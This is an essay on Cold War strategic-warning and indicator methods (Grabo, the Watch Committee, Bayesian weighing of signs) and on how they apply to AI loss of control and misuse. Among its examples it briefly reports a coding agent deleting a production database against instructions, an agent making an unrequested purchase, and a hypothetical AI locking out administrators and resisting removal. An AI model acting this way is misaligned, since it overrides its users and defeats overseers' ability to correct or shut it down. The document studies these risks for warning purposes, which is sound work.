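# Strategic warning and indicator methods applied to AI catastrophe

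## Strategic warning and the work of Cynthia Grabo

Strategic warning is the branch of intelligence work in which analysts try to judge whether a grave threat is developing, early enough for a government to prepare. It took shape in the United States and Britain at the start of the Cold War, when the threat was a surprise Soviet attack. Its main tool is the indicator list, which sets out the steps an enemy would have to take, or would probably take, before going to war, such as recalling reservists or moving troops out of their barracks. Analysts compile the list in advance and watch for those steps. When the pattern begins to look like preparation for war, they report it to the people who can act.

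In 2025 and 2026 several organisations published lists of this kind for artificial intelligence (AI). They cover the danger that people lose control of an AI system and the danger that people deliberately use one to cause catastrophic harm. Whether a method for watching armies can be applied to these dangers depends on what the method involves. The American analyst Cynthia Grabo wrote the standard account of it.

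### Grabo and the Watch Committee

Grabo was a graduate student at the University of Chicago when US Army Intelligence recruited her, shortly after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. She specialised in strategic warning from 1949 until she retired three decades later.

The speciality was then about a year old. *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, a chapter of the history *The Next War*, traces it to 1948, when a coup in Czechoslovakia prompted British and American analysts to look for signs that the Red Army was about to seize Berlin. The British gave the Americans a checklist. The Americans produced a much longer one with 112 indicators, which Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee cut to 81. Early in 1949, State Department officials proposed an ad hoc committee to pool the evidence, but the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) resisted because it considered the task its own.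 The agencies were still negotiating a charter when North Korean tanks crossed the 38th parallel in June 1950. By the end of that autumn, a Watch Committee drawn from all the main intelligence agencies was responsible for issuing a weekly report on signs of hostile Soviet or Communist intentions. Its permanent staff, the National Indications Center, was created only in 1954.

Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators* describes the committee's weekly routine from the inside. The Center's staff of 25 and the agencies sifted incoming reports from Friday to Monday. The Center circulated a draft agenda on Monday afternoon, and each agency held a preparatory meeting on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning the committee, made up of senior officers, spent two to three hours reviewing the evidence and drafting its conclusions. Comments and corrections followed on Thursday, and the printed report went out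 on Friday. Patton conceded that the procedure was ponderous, but he thought it proved useful in emergencies because officials who regularly settled small disagreements together could settle large ones quickly. A conclusion sometimes reached the White House within an hour of the call to meet.

How much warning all this could give was uncertain from the start. In 1954 officials estimated that they would have between thirty days and six months of warning if the Soviet Union mobilised fully before attacking. In the same estimate, they expected this to shrink by 1957 to a few hours, or to nothing beyond what radar could provide.

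The committee also had critics inside the government. *The Watch Committee*, a declassified memorandum, lists among their complaints that the Center acted more like the committee's secretariat than a warning centre, and that it had no direct tie to the American indications centres abroad. A CIA report of 1974 called for an overhaul, and in March 1975 a new Strategic Warning Staff of ten analysts replaced both the committee and the Center. *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975), an internal memorandum of that month, briefly mentions one reason for the change, which was that the old system's agreed conclusions had tended towards the lowest common denominator. The new staff could seek contributions from the agencies and still publish its own assessment. Responsibility for national warning later passed to a single senior official, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning. *Indications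 and Warning Methodology for Strategic Intelligence* (Kimmelman, 2017) records that the director of national intelligence abolished the post in 2011.

Grabo was a senior researcher and writer for the Watch Committee throughout its existence, and her books drew on that work. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued her *Handbook of Warning Intelligence* as a classified document in the summer of 1972 and followed it with two more classified volumes, the last in 1974. Analysts trained on the classified handbook for years. A short unclassified monograph appeared in 1987. After the government declassified the handbook, Jan Goldman, who taught warning at the Joint Military Intelligence College, helped her condense the three volumes into one, and the college published the result as *Anticipating Surprise* (2002).

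Almost every example in the book comes from the Second World War or the Cold War. Grabo wrote its introduction in January 2002, four months after the attacks of 11 September, and wrote that the analytic problems had hardly changed even though the enemy had. She named five recurring failings, the first of which was a poor perception of threats that are improbable but potentially very dangerous. Applying her method to AI requires a similar assumption, that the analytic problems stay much the same when the threat changes. Grabo based her claim on experience and did not test it.

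### What warning is and is not

Grabo described warning as "an intangible, an abstraction, a theory, a deduction, a perception, a belief". An analyst reaches it by reasoning, and nobody can confirm or refute it until it is too late. Two officials who read the same papers may hold the belief with very different strength, depending on their preconceptions, their confidence in the person briefing them and, Grabo adds, their health and what they had for breakfast. She thought it a mistake to treat warning as something a government either has or lacks, as people commonly do when they ask whether the United States "had warning" of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

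Someone therefore has to interpret the facts before they amount to a warning. Grabo compares the process to a trial, in which indications serve as testimony and someone still has to reach a verdict. A large body of evidence may fail to convict because it is circumstantial, or because the accused has a good reputation and no obvious motive, while a few facts may suffice if they convince the right people. She still insists on exhaustive research more strongly than on almost any other point. Before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one group of analysts followed the Soviet Union and Berlin while another followed Latin America, and the two worked largely apart almost until the missiles were discovered. They mostly missed the possibility that Moscow's apparent expectation of a Berlin settlement that year was connected to Cuba.

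She also separates warning from current intelligence, the daily reporting of what is new. Preparations for war may begin months before an attack, and new signs often become scarcer in the last days. Daily reports then contain little about the threat, and readers may conclude that the danger is receding when it is steady or growing.

Grabo's view that warning does not come from a majority is more contentious. She writes that in crisis after crisis, the most nearly correct judgement belonged to a minority within each agency, so the usual dissenting footnote by one agency did not capture it. She offers no count, and dissenters who turn out right are easy to remember. There must have been others who foresaw attacks that never came. Her practical advice to give experienced people who disagree a hearing needs less support than the generalisation does.

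A warning of attack can only state a probability, because the attack depends on decisions that people can still reverse. Officials dislike this and press for a yes or no, or for proof that nobody could supply. Grabo herself is not always careful with probability. She says that Pearl Harbor, the North Korean attack and the closing of the Berlin border in 1961 were in fact very probable, and that Americans did not know it. She is reasoning from hindsight here, since an unlikely event can still happen. A few lines later she makes the more defensible claim that these events were at least good possibilities and deserved more thought than they got.

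The best-known part of Grabo's definition is that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that he has been warned. An ominous phrase deep inside a long report does not count, and neither does a judgement that editors have qualified until it is vague. In *A Watchman for All Seasons*, Davis gives as a fair example of success the warning machinery's judgement, several weeks before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, that the Soviets were militarily ready to intervene if the Kremlin considered it necessary. But Grabo specifically criticizes this kind of sentence. Saying that an adversary can act if he chooses may reassure a busy reader that the adversary has not yet chosen to, when most of the evidence suggests that he has.

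Grabo illustrates the whole doctrine with the Chinese intervention in Korea in 1950. On 3 October Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that their forces would enter the war if American and United Nations troops crossed the 38th parallel. On 15 October President Truman and General MacArthur, the commander in the field, met on Wake Island, and both thought intervention unlikely. American forces were in contact with Chinese troops in Korea from about 26 October. On 15 November the interagency committee in Washington reached a judgement that Grabo calls a substantial warning, though not as loud or clear as it might have been. The great Chinese offensive began on 26 November and nearly destroyed the allied force, because no one had ordered the advance to stop or prepared a defence. Grabo concludes that having the intelligence made no difference, and that one staff officer who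 had convinced MacArthur in time could have changed the outcome.

A warning exists only if a decision-maker receives it and recognises it as one, and it succeeds only if the decision-maker also believes it and acts. A warning can therefore be given and ignored, which Grabo believes happened during much of her career. In her introduction, she recalls an interagency discussion in which someone pointed out that indications analysts had forecast both the North Korean attack and the Chinese intervention. A newcomer replied that they "couldn't have done a very good job, because no one believed you". However, Grabo writes in her 1987 monograph, *Warning Intelligence*, that the North Korean attack caught the intelligence agencies largely by surprise. Both statements can be true if a few analysts foresaw the attack and their agencies did not, but then the credit belongs to those individuals and the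 system failed. Successes are also hard to count because, as Grabo points out, a government that heeds a warning and prevents an attack can rarely prove that the warning was the cause.

### Four terms

The vocabulary of the field is small, and much confusion comes from using one of its terms for another.

| Term | Meaning | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic warning | A judgement, conveyed in time to prepare, that a grave threat of a certain kind is developing | Weeks before any attack, analysts tell the president that a neighbour's mobilisation probably means war |
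| Tactical warning | Notice that a specific harmful event is imminent or has begun | Radar picks up bombers on their way to the target |
| Indicator | Something that analysts would expect to happen if the threat were developing, and that they list in advance | "Call-up of reservists", as an entry on a list |
| Indication | Evidence that a listed indicator has in fact occurred | An agent reports that reservists in one district have received their papers |

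An indication differs from an indicator in that it has been observed rather than only expected. Grabo complains that many non-specialists miss this distinction, and Patton admits that everyone, himself included, tends to lose sight of it in ordinary speech. They define an indicator slightly differently. For Patton it is a major action that the Soviets *must* take before they are ready for war, while for Grabo it is a known or theoretical step that an adversary *should or may* take. Her definition allows many more entries on a list, but each supports a weaker inference. She also defines an indication more broadly, to include a photograph, a fragment of a report or even the absence of something, provided that it seems to give some insight into what the enemy will do.

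As Grabo uses the term, strategic warning may come months before an attack or become possible only at the last moment. Writers have never agreed on the term's meaning, and Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, would drop the words "strategic" and "tactical" altogether.

### Loss of control and misuse

The vocabulary of early warning had reached the debate over AI by 2025. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that governments had no workable definition of loss of control, so officials might raise false alarms over minor mishaps and miss the early signs of a serious case. The published indicator lists for AI date from the same short period, including one from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

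Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, constrain or stop an AI system, or restore it to a safe state. Official definitions vary in how much they cover. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment with contributors from many countries, adds the condition that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the European definition covers that accident, but the report's does not, because the users regained control easily.

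To sort such cases, they reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They placed each scenario by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and from this distinguished three degrees of loss of control.

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and that people can stop at little or no cost. The wiped database is one example. Another is an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
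- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal; they take the systems offline in the end, and recovery is slow. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- Strict loss of control covers harm that is both maximal and permanent, above all human extinction. The other four scenarios fall here.

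The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in losses. This is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 US government risk assessment used to count a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The upper threshold is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Stix and colleagues do not consider deviation to be loss of control proper, though they acknowledge that some deviations may be early signs of something worse.

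The scheme is only a rough guide to what a given sign is a sign of. Economic damage stands in for both severity and persistence, so both axes of the graph show the same estimate. The scale is also logarithmic. A scenario that costs *d* dollars scores 100 × log(*d*) / log(5.5 × 10¹⁴), which puts $1.4 billion at 62 and extinction, at a notional $550 trillion, at 100. Bounded loss of control lies between these scores, a range in which the worst case costs several hundred thousand times as much as the mildest. A warning of "bounded" loss of control could therefore refer to a bad cyber incident or to a devastating war. The review also left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, so the scheme has no obvious place for a future in which people survive but never regain control.

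The other danger is misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, for instance to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Misuse is closer than the first danger to the problem Grabo studied, because the people involved have a purpose, need materials and skills to carry it out, and may leave traces while acquiring them.

Loss of control need not involve an adversary in that sense. Stix and colleagues distinguish two triggers for it: misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and plain malfunction. A misaligned system might prepare and conceal, as an enemy general staff does, but a malfunctioning one prepares nothing, so there would be no indicators in Grabo's sense of steps towards hostilities. The table therefore defines an indicator more broadly, as something analysts would expect to see if the threat were developing. Timing is also less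 clear than in Grabo's work, because an attack begins on a particular day, while Stix and colleagues call loss of control a creeping problem, in which people may be unable to say when control was lost and the damage may come long afterwards.

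## How an indicator list is built and read

Analysts first list what an adversary must do, or would probably do, before attacking. Intelligence officers then direct their collection at those steps and compile the indications that come in. Finally, someone has to analyze the indications together and judge what they mean. Grabo wrote in her 1987 monograph that studies had often traced warning failures to poor analysis rather than poor collection.

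### Compiling the list

Analysts compile an indicator list from logic and long precedent, the adversary's doctrine, and its conduct in recent crises. Logic alone gives a short list, because any country that means to attack must supply its forces, move or at least alert them, and issue the order. Doctrine adds detail, and Grabo valued it because staff officers tend to do in war what they learned in school. If a country's law lets the army hold reservists for only three months in peacetime, an analyst who knows the law will notice when the army keeps them longer. A recent crisis is the best guide, but only if it ended in war, because when a crisis subsides, nobody can be sure which of the observed measures were real preparations.

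The lists grew long. Instead of a single entry for "mobilization of manpower", a list might have a dozen or more for particular actions within a mobilisation. Compilers also kept entries for developments that collectors would probably never observe, in case they happened to see one. For a time compilers sorted the entries by how long before an attack each development would occur, but they gave this up after finding that the timing varied too much. In 1956 the Soviet Union made all its preparations against the Hungarian revolt in a few days, whereas in 1968 some Soviet units reached the Czechoslovak border more than three months before they crossed it.

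Nobody has watched an AI catastrophe develop from beginning to end, so people who compile AI indicator lists have to rely on reasoning and on smaller incidents. As with a crisis that subsided, it is unclear whether those incidents could have led to a catastrophe.

Asking what an adversary must do also assumes that someone is planning. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid based on more than two dozen cases, distinguishes sudden hostile action by a unified actor, the abrupt failure of a complex system, and the slow transformation of a whole domain. It recommends regular review of warning indicators for hostile action, and suggests looking for feedback loops and possible triggers when analyzing system failures. Misuse of AI is hostile action, a malfunction is closer to a system failure, and a gradual surrender of decisions to machines is closer to a slow transformation.

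### Collecting and compiling the indications

Grabo found that collectors in the field, who were all supposed to carry the list and look for its entries, treated it as one more document to keep in the safe. Headquarters practically never sent them a query that referred to it, and analysts there seldom consulted it either. When trouble starts, a collector needs to know exactly what to look for in his own area and needs relief from routine requests. Grabo thought the greatest benefit might come from compiling the list, because experts on an adversary's army and experts on warning have to go through the adversary's likely steps together in detail.

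She prefers to compile indications in a chronology. The analyst records every fact, rumour or oddity that might bear on the threat, under the date it happened rather than the date someone reported it. The analyst also records their own side's actions, since the adversary may be responding to them. The method works because a large decision sets many things in motion at once. A change in propaganda and a secret call-up of reservists may seem unrelated until the analyst sees that they began at the same time.

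Critics complained that chronologies link events that merely coincide. Grabo accepted that this could happen, but replied that in retrospect more of the information nearly always proved relevant than most people had thought. However, she was looking back at crises. A chronology of a quiet year would also contain coincidences, but few people would go back to study them.

Analysts must also agree on how much proof a report needs before it counts as an indication. Order-of-battle analysts, who keep the record of an adversary's military units, wanted to identify and locate each unit before they accepted that it had moved, while warning analysts treated the movements they could see as a sample of a larger total. In the summer of 1950, reports accumulated that Chinese troops were travelling north, but the order-of-battle analysts did not accept until about 1 October that elements of some six armies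 were in Manchuria. Grabo estimates that their standard delayed warning of the build-up by at least six weeks. A looser standard would also admit more false reports, but her examples do not measure this effect because the build-up was real in each of them.

The number of indicators marked positive is a poor guide to the danger, even when the list is good. A major national mobilisation involves only a small fraction of the indicators on a comprehensive list, and collectors see only some of those. Grabo wrote that merely ticking off items had never produced warning and never would.

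### Judging what they mean together

For the final judgement she offers five questions:

1. Is the leadership committed to the objective?
2. Could military action achieve it, at least in part?
3. Do the forces have the capability, or are they building it up?
4. Have the political options run out?
5. Is the risk low, or at least tolerable?

Five firm answers of "yes" mean the chances of an attack are high. One "no" makes an attack less likely, and several make it improbable. Grabo applied the questions to past crises. For the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia and the Israeli attack of June 1967, all the answers were "yes". For the Soviet border dispute with China in 1969, only the first answer was "yes", and the two countries did not go to war.

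The remaining two cases are less encouraging. Israeli analysts judged that Egypt could not defeat Israel, and they were largely right. President Sadat attacked in October 1973 anyway because he expected even a military failure to bring the political result he wanted. The Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 also fails the test, since the risk was extremely high. Of the three cases that received a "no", then, one ended in peace and two in surprise. Grabo allows for miscalculation and desperation, and for leaders who may be acting irrationally she asks only two questions, about obsession with the goal and the build-up of force. But she chose and scored all five cases knowing how they had ended. Answering the questions also requires seeing the aims and risks as the adversary sees them, which would be even harder with an AI system than with a foreign government.

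### Capabilities and intentions

Grabo argues that national intelligence should assess what an enemy intends as well as what he can do, because governments want to know what is going to happen. When they are surprised, it is no comfort that someone had told them the event was possible. An old military rule holds that intelligence should estimate only what an enemy can do. This suits a field commander, who must be ready for the worst attack the opposing army could mount. The Allied advance in Korea nearly ended in disaster because the commanders discounted China's capability based on a guess about its intentions.

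She also argues that capabilities are hard to judge, sometimes harder than intentions. In the 1950s American analysts greatly overestimated Soviet missile strength, and in 1950 Chinese deployments to Manchuria were probably at least double most estimates. For years analysts had little doubt that North Vietnam meant to supply its units in the South through Laos, but they found it very hard to establish how much got through.

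She infers intentions largely from capabilities. States do not ordinarily assemble large forces at great expense unless they expect to use them, so an extraordinary build-up is often the best single indication of intent. For the same reason, she gives military preparations more weight than speeches and propaganda once a crisis has begun. An army cannot fight without these preparations, and outsiders can see many of them. Calling up half a million reservists or diverting factories to weapons also costs far more than a propaganda campaign, and a government that only wanted to bluff could do so for less money.

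Grabo acknowledges that a build-up may be defensive, or may be a form of pressure that ends when the other side gives way. In the second case, she argues, the conclusion about intent was still correct, because the state would have attacked if it had not obtained what it wanted. By her account, the United States did not bomb the missile bases in Cuba because the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. Her argument may well be right about Cuba, but as a general rule it makes the inference from build-up to intent very hard to refute, because the absence of an attack does not count against it.

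The argument from cost applies poorly to AI. Companies spend heavily on building more capable systems because they expect to sell them, and they would do so whether or not a catastrophe was developing. Capability is still necessary for the danger, as an army is for war. But an analyst would need to see behaviour that commercial development does not already explain before inferring that a system would use its abilities against people.

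### Czechoslovakia in 1968

In 1968, reformers in Czechoslovakia were loosening the Communist Party's hold on the country. The Soviet leaders were known to be preoccupied with the reforms, but analysts disagreed over whether Moscow was preparing to invade or only applying pressure. The table lists the main indications that Grabo describes and how American intelligence read them.

| When | What happened | How analysts read it |
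|---|---|---|
| 7–9 May | Soviet units mobilised and moved to the border, and one regiment reportedly drew ammunition | They did not detect the call-up of reservists that filled these units |
| June | Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia for a Warsaw Pact exercise called Sumava | They never established the number, and their estimates were probably too low |
| July | The Soviet Union mobilised the invasion force and took trucks and drivers from the harvest | They recognised the mobilisation largely because the Soviets announced it |
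| End of July | More Soviet divisions began to enter Poland | Warning analysts reported a substantial force, while order-of-battle analysts waited for unit identifications |
| About 1 August | Deployments around Czechoslovakia appeared complete | They judged the forces highly ready to invade |
| Early to mid-August | The two governments reached a tenuous agreement, but military preparations continued | They put less stress on the capability to invade |
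| 20–21 August | The invasion began shortly before midnight | Some policy officials complained afterwards that the warning had not been more specific |

The reports from Poland show how an indication first reaches an analyst. Early on, tourists and other travellers volunteered half a dozen accounts of heavy troop movements within two or three days. Western observers then found two assembly areas near Warsaw, which they were not allowed to enter. Even the warning analysts, whom their colleagues considered alarmist, would hardly have believed how many Soviet divisions were there. The true number was 11 or 12, and the normal number was two.

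The supply effort was perhaps the decisive evidence for analysts who expected an invasion. Troops around the border could, with some difficulty, be explained as a threat meant to frighten the Czechoslovak government, but the supply effort was harder to explain that way. The Soviet army had to mobilise reserve transport units and take civilian trucks at the height of the harvest, when farms most needed them, to carry supplies from the Soviet Union to forward bases. Moscow called much of this an exercise. Grabo thought it looked nothing like one and could conceive of no need for it except an invasion. She may be too confident, because a threat has to look real to work, though a government that was only bluffing would have had much less disruptive ways to do it.

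The agencies described the Soviet capability clearly but put off judging whether Moscow would use it, apparently hoping for more specific information. When nothing happened in the first days of August, concern eased. Many people expected the Soviet leaders to wait for the Czechoslovak party congress in September. Others, Grabo believes, had persuaded themselves that good relations with the United States mattered more to Moscow than its hold on Eastern Europe. If the agreement had settled the matter, the preparations should have slackened. But the supply effort continued after it, and the Soviets did not announce the end of their rear services "exercise" until 10 August.

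Both camps could see most of the same troops and trucks, but they disagreed about how much more likely these were to appear before an invasion than during a pressure campaign.

### What a sign is worth

How well a sign separates a threat from its rivals is its diagnosticity. The likelihood ratio measures it:

likelihood ratio = P(sign | threat) / P(sign | no threat)

A sign's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the sign if the threat is developing, divided by the probability of seeing it if the threat is not developing. Seeing the sign makes the threat more probable if the ratio is above 1 and less probable if it is below 1. A ratio of 1 means the sign carries no information about the threat.

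Grabo tells analysts to ask how rare a sign is, which means estimating the lower term of the ratio: how often the sign has occurred in peacetime, including in crises that passed without war. Full national mobilisation and the release of nuclear weapons to field commanders almost never happen except in preparation for war, so their ratios are very large. She therefore objects to the common saying that all indicators are ambiguous.

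A step can be necessary for an attack and still have a low ratio. For example, an army must move troops to attack, but it also moves them for large exercises. Patton defines an indicator as something the Soviets must do before they are ready. Such a step is most useful for ruling an attack out, because its absence is strong evidence against one. To show that an attack is coming, a list needs steps that seldom occur otherwise, including some that an attacker might skip.

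Not seeing an expected step is evidence against an attack only if collectors could have seen it. Suppose the step always precedes an attack and never happens otherwise, and collectors would notice it with probability *d*. Failing to see it then has a likelihood ratio of 1 − *d*. If *d* is 0.9, the ratio is 0.1, which is reassuring, but if *d* is 0.1, the ratio is 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way. Grabo likewise tells analysts to distinguish true negative indications from a lack of information, and to avoid the phrase "we have no evidence that" when they had little chance of getting any.

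The likelihood ratio also depends on which situations count as "no threat", and an analyst who leaves out the innocent explanation that best fits the evidence will greatly overrate the sign. Suppose a troop movement has a probability of 0.9 before an invasion, 0.6 during a campaign of pressure and 0.01 in quiet times. Compared with quiet times alone, its ratio is 90. If pressure and quiet are equally likely when no invasion is coming, the probability of seeing the movement without an invasion is the average of 0.6 and 0.01, or 0.305, and the ratio falls to about 3.

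Bayes' rule describes how a sign should change an existing estimate. In its odds form, it reads:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

When several independent signs appear, the analyst multiplies the odds by the ratio for each one. Suppose the odds of a threat are 1:99, a probability of 1%, and three signs appear with ratios of 5, 3 and 1.2. The product of the ratios is 18, so the odds become 18:99. The probability is now 18/(18 + 99), or about 15%.

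A tally sheet would count each of these signs equally, although the first is far stronger evidence than the last. About fifteen independent signs with a ratio of 1.2 would have the same combined effect as the other two.

The starting odds matter just as much. If they were 1:9, a probability of 10%, the same signs would give odds of 18:9, a probability of about 67%. Grabo remarks that daily reports of a normal situation are usually right, even without good evidence, because things are fairly normal about 95% of the time. A military analyst can at least base the starting odds on a long record of mostly quiet years. There is no such record for AI catastrophe, so two people who agree on the value of every sign may still reach very different probabilities because they chose different starting odds.

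### Signs that share a cause

The calculation above assumed that the signs were independent. If the second sign only repeats the first, it adds no information, so its ratio is 1. The product then falls from 18 to 6, and the probability is 6/105, or about 6%, rather than the 15% calculated by counting both signs.

Reports often repeat one another. Grabo writes that in a crisis the analyst receives many situation reports that repeat raw data from 48 hours earlier, and can hardly read everything. She adds in her 1987 monograph that redundant information can seriously impede analysis when a crisis is moving fast. Filing by the date of the event also helps here, because two accounts of the same troop train are then filed together.

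It is harder to notice when signs are truly separate events with a common cause. A large military exercise may call up reservists, use fuel that civilians need and tie up railway wagons. An analyst who has already seen the call-up should expect the shortages, whether an exercise or a war lies behind it. The correct ratio for a second sign therefore takes the first as given:

P(second sign | first sign, threat) / P(second sign | first sign, no threat)

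If the second sign in the example had a ratio of 3 by itself but only 1.5 once the first was known, the product would be 9 and the probability about 8%. Correlated signs mislead because each looks like new support for the threat, even though an innocent explanation for one would also explain most of the others. A chronology can make this worse by showing that several measures began in the same week, which does suggest a common decision, but that decision could have been to hold an exercise.

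Warning analysts can also count the same evidence twice when they treat what they see as a sample. If one unit has drawn ammunition, they can reasonably suppose that others have too, but counting those supposed cases as further evidence uses the one sighting again. AI incidents can overlap in much the same way, for example when several involve the same model or the same faulty test environment.

Dependence between two signs can also make them stronger evidence together than separately. Grabo notes that analysts rightly dismiss violent propaganda from a state with no means to act, and tend to explain a partial mobilisation in calm times as an exercise. When a mobilisation happens during a political crisis, the mobilisation and the crisis each make an innocent explanation of the other less likely. A fixed table of weights for individual indicators would miss this, so someone has to consider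 the signs together.

### Whether structured methods improve judgement

Grabo only partly accepted this kind of arithmetic. She liked having to examine each piece of evidence against every hypothesis, including the unpopular ones, and thought this showed where people really differed. But she expected analysts to disagree about which reports to include and to adjust their ratios when the result made them uncomfortable. She also suspected that the method might make them easier to deceive. She thought it did not matter whether the answer came to 75% or 65%, which is reasonable in the middle of the scale. But for a rare and very grave danger, the difference between 1%, 6% and 15% may determine whether anyone acts. How high the figure must be to justify an alarm is a separate question.

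Grabo's evidence that Bayes' rule helps is limited. She cites university experiments, on problems unrelated to intelligence, in which people who used the rule reached higher probabilities after several positive signs than people who judged by intuition. She gives no figures, and a higher estimate is not necessarily more accurate. Someone also later applied the rule to the information on Chinese intervention in Korea and got odds of 3:1, or 75%, as of mid-November 1950. Grabo thought the best-informed warning analysts would have given odds as high as 5:1, or 83%. Nobody asked them for odds at the time, so the 3:1 result can't be compared with their actual estimates.

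A footnote in her 2002 book cites an experiment by Robert Folker, which the Joint Military Intelligence College published in 2000. Analysts examined competing hypotheses for two well-documented international scenarios and made warning decisions. According to the note, familiarity with structured methods gave analysts an advantage, "ideally resulting in greater warning accuracy". The note doesn't give the number of participants or their scores, and the experiment didn't test the use of indicator lists.

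Newer techniques keep the central idea of an indicator list. Batchelder's *Combating Surprise* proposes that analysts set out a pathway of the steps or conditions that would have to precede an event. He built the technique from declassified accounts of intelligence successes, post-mortems of failures and his own experience. Such material can suggest a good method, but testing the method requires cases that its designer did not learn from. Grabo distrusted retrospective trials because they cannot recreate the pressure of a crisis and tend to leave out the irrelevant reports that analysts had to read at the time. She wanted analysts to try the methods on live crises. These trials would have to include crises that end without war, because otherwise a method that always predicted war would score perfectly.

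## The gap between strategic and tactical warning

In the summer of 1968, American analysts disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would invade Czechoslovakia, and they never answered the separate question of when. Grabo considered it normal not to know the date. In *Strategic Warning*, an article from the early 1970s, she argued that analysts have a good chance of telling whether an enemy is preparing to attack but a poor chance of telling when the attack will come.

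Official doctrine had assumed the opposite, that evidence accumulates as the attack approaches. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's dictionary defined strategic warning as notice that hostilities "may be imminent". According to a 1966 national estimate, intelligence would probably not detect a Soviet intention to attack until a few hours beforehand, if at all. Grabo replied that the most visible preparations come early. An army needs weeks to move its divisions and supplies forward, and it can almost never hide this entirely. The remaining steps, such as issuing ammunition and giving the final order, require little open activity. A commander whose troops are in position can also change the date at a few hours' notice. In a study Grabo cites of 162 operations for which the attacker had set a date, about 51% began on schedule, 44% late and 5% early.

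Accurate strategic warning does not guarantee tactical warning, as Japan found in 1945. For seven months the Japanese watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East. They correctly judged that the Soviet Union would attack their army in Manchuria, and by July they had worked out that it would be ready at any time after 1 August. The attack came around midnight on 8 August, and the army in Manchuria had no immediate warning.

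In Korea in June 1950, American intelligence had neither strategic nor tactical warning, and Grabo thinks the lack of strategic warning helped cause the lack of tactical warning. Because few people expected an attack, the agencies had assigned little collection to North Korea. When they did detect some of the final troop movements, they took them for exercises, which is an easy mistake to make when nobody has already judged the threat to be serious.

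### Two ways to draw the line

In her 1987 monograph, Grabo separates the two kinds of warning by how much time they leave to respond. Tactical warning means that the attack has begun, or is so close that the attacker can no longer recall his forces. It goes mainly to military commanders, who have almost no time to redeploy. Strategic warning is any warning early enough for decision-makers to take countermeasures. She adds that intelligence services usually issue a series of reports, which should become firmer as the evidence grows, rather than one decisive warning.

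In *Strategic Warning* (2003), Jack Davis, who had worked for or with the CIA since 1956, distinguishes strategic from tactical warning by how much detail each contains. For him, tactical warning concerns a particular incident, and the analyst tries to establish who will strike, where, when and how. Strategic warning concerns a change in the level or character of a threat. It rests largely on inference, describes the danger in general terms, and should arrive well before there are signs of any specific incident. Davis concedes that the distinction may be arbitrary.

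The two definitions agree about most cases but not all. Suppose an informant reports in March that a certain group will bomb a certain embassy in June. This is strategic warning by Grabo's definition, because the government has three months to act, but tactical warning by Davis's, because the report identifies the attacker, the target and the date. Grabo also uses indicator lists to give strategic warning that a particular country is preparing for war, whereas Davis wants strategic warning to come before such specific indicators appear. Much of Grabo's work on Czechoslovakia would therefore count as tactical warning under Davis's definition.

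Proctor would replace the terms "strategic warning" and "tactical warning" with a definition of warning as a mission, a communication and a mindset. This does not solve the practical problem that a government may know a great deal about a danger in general but very little about the next event.

### Preparing to be surprised

Davis argues that good intelligence can make tactical surprise rarer but cannot eliminate it, because no service can penetrate every plot. Attackers learn from earlier attempts just as defenders do, and a simple deception or a small change of method may surprise a defender watching for the old method. Political upheavals abroad are hard to time because too many groups and leaders interact. Even an analyst with a sound tactical case may fail to persuade officials who are busy, remember earlier warnings that came to nothing, and worry about the cost of unnecessary precautions.

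If some attacks will always come without notice, a government has to prepare for them before it knows the details. Davis thinks the purpose of strategic warning is to prompt this preparation. He compares the government to a homeowner guarding against burglars. Outdoor lights deter some burglars, good locks stop others, and an alarm makes any who get in leave sooner. The homeowner can take these measures without knowing which night a burglar will come or which window he will try. But the homeowner has to pay for them without knowing whether anyone will ever try to break in, and has to decide how much to spend on this danger when there are also fires and floods to insure against.

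Davis therefore judges warning by the damage it prevents rather than by how often its predictions come true. He cites the view of some intelligence scholars that a well-prepared government with no notice of an attack will limit the damage better than an unprepared government that has notice. This is plausible for threats that strike in many similar ways, because the same defenses work against many of them. It is less convincing for a novel threat, because people may not know from a general warning what defenses to build.

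Davis's main example is al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001. Most commentators treated them as a tactical surprise, since nobody in authority knew the date, the flights or the targets. According to the public record, however, intelligence agencies had said clearly and often in the preceding months that the likelihood of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was high and rising. Many of the responsible officials had received and believed this judgement. Studies inside and outside the government had begun to recommend stricter screening of air passengers, closer cooperation between intelligence and law enforcement, and firmer enforcement of immigration law, but the government did not take protective measures on a scale that matched the threat. Davis leaves open whether this was a success or a failure of strategic warning by intelligence, saying that the answer depends largely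 on the standard applied. He writes that the national security agencies, including intelligence, failed to produce suitable and affordable measures for better preparedness.

One explanation Davis mentions is that the warning was inconvenient. Officials accepted it in one sense, but were less committed to it than they might have been if they had reached the conclusion themselves. Acting would have meant spending money, inconveniencing travellers and offending interest groups and bureaucracies. Davis proposes that the officials who would have to act take part in the analysis from the start, including the choice of topics. He also wants more analysts for strategic warning, which he believes suffered most from the staff cuts of the 1990s. After the attacks, intelligence leaders moved a sizeable additional share of analysts to tactical work.

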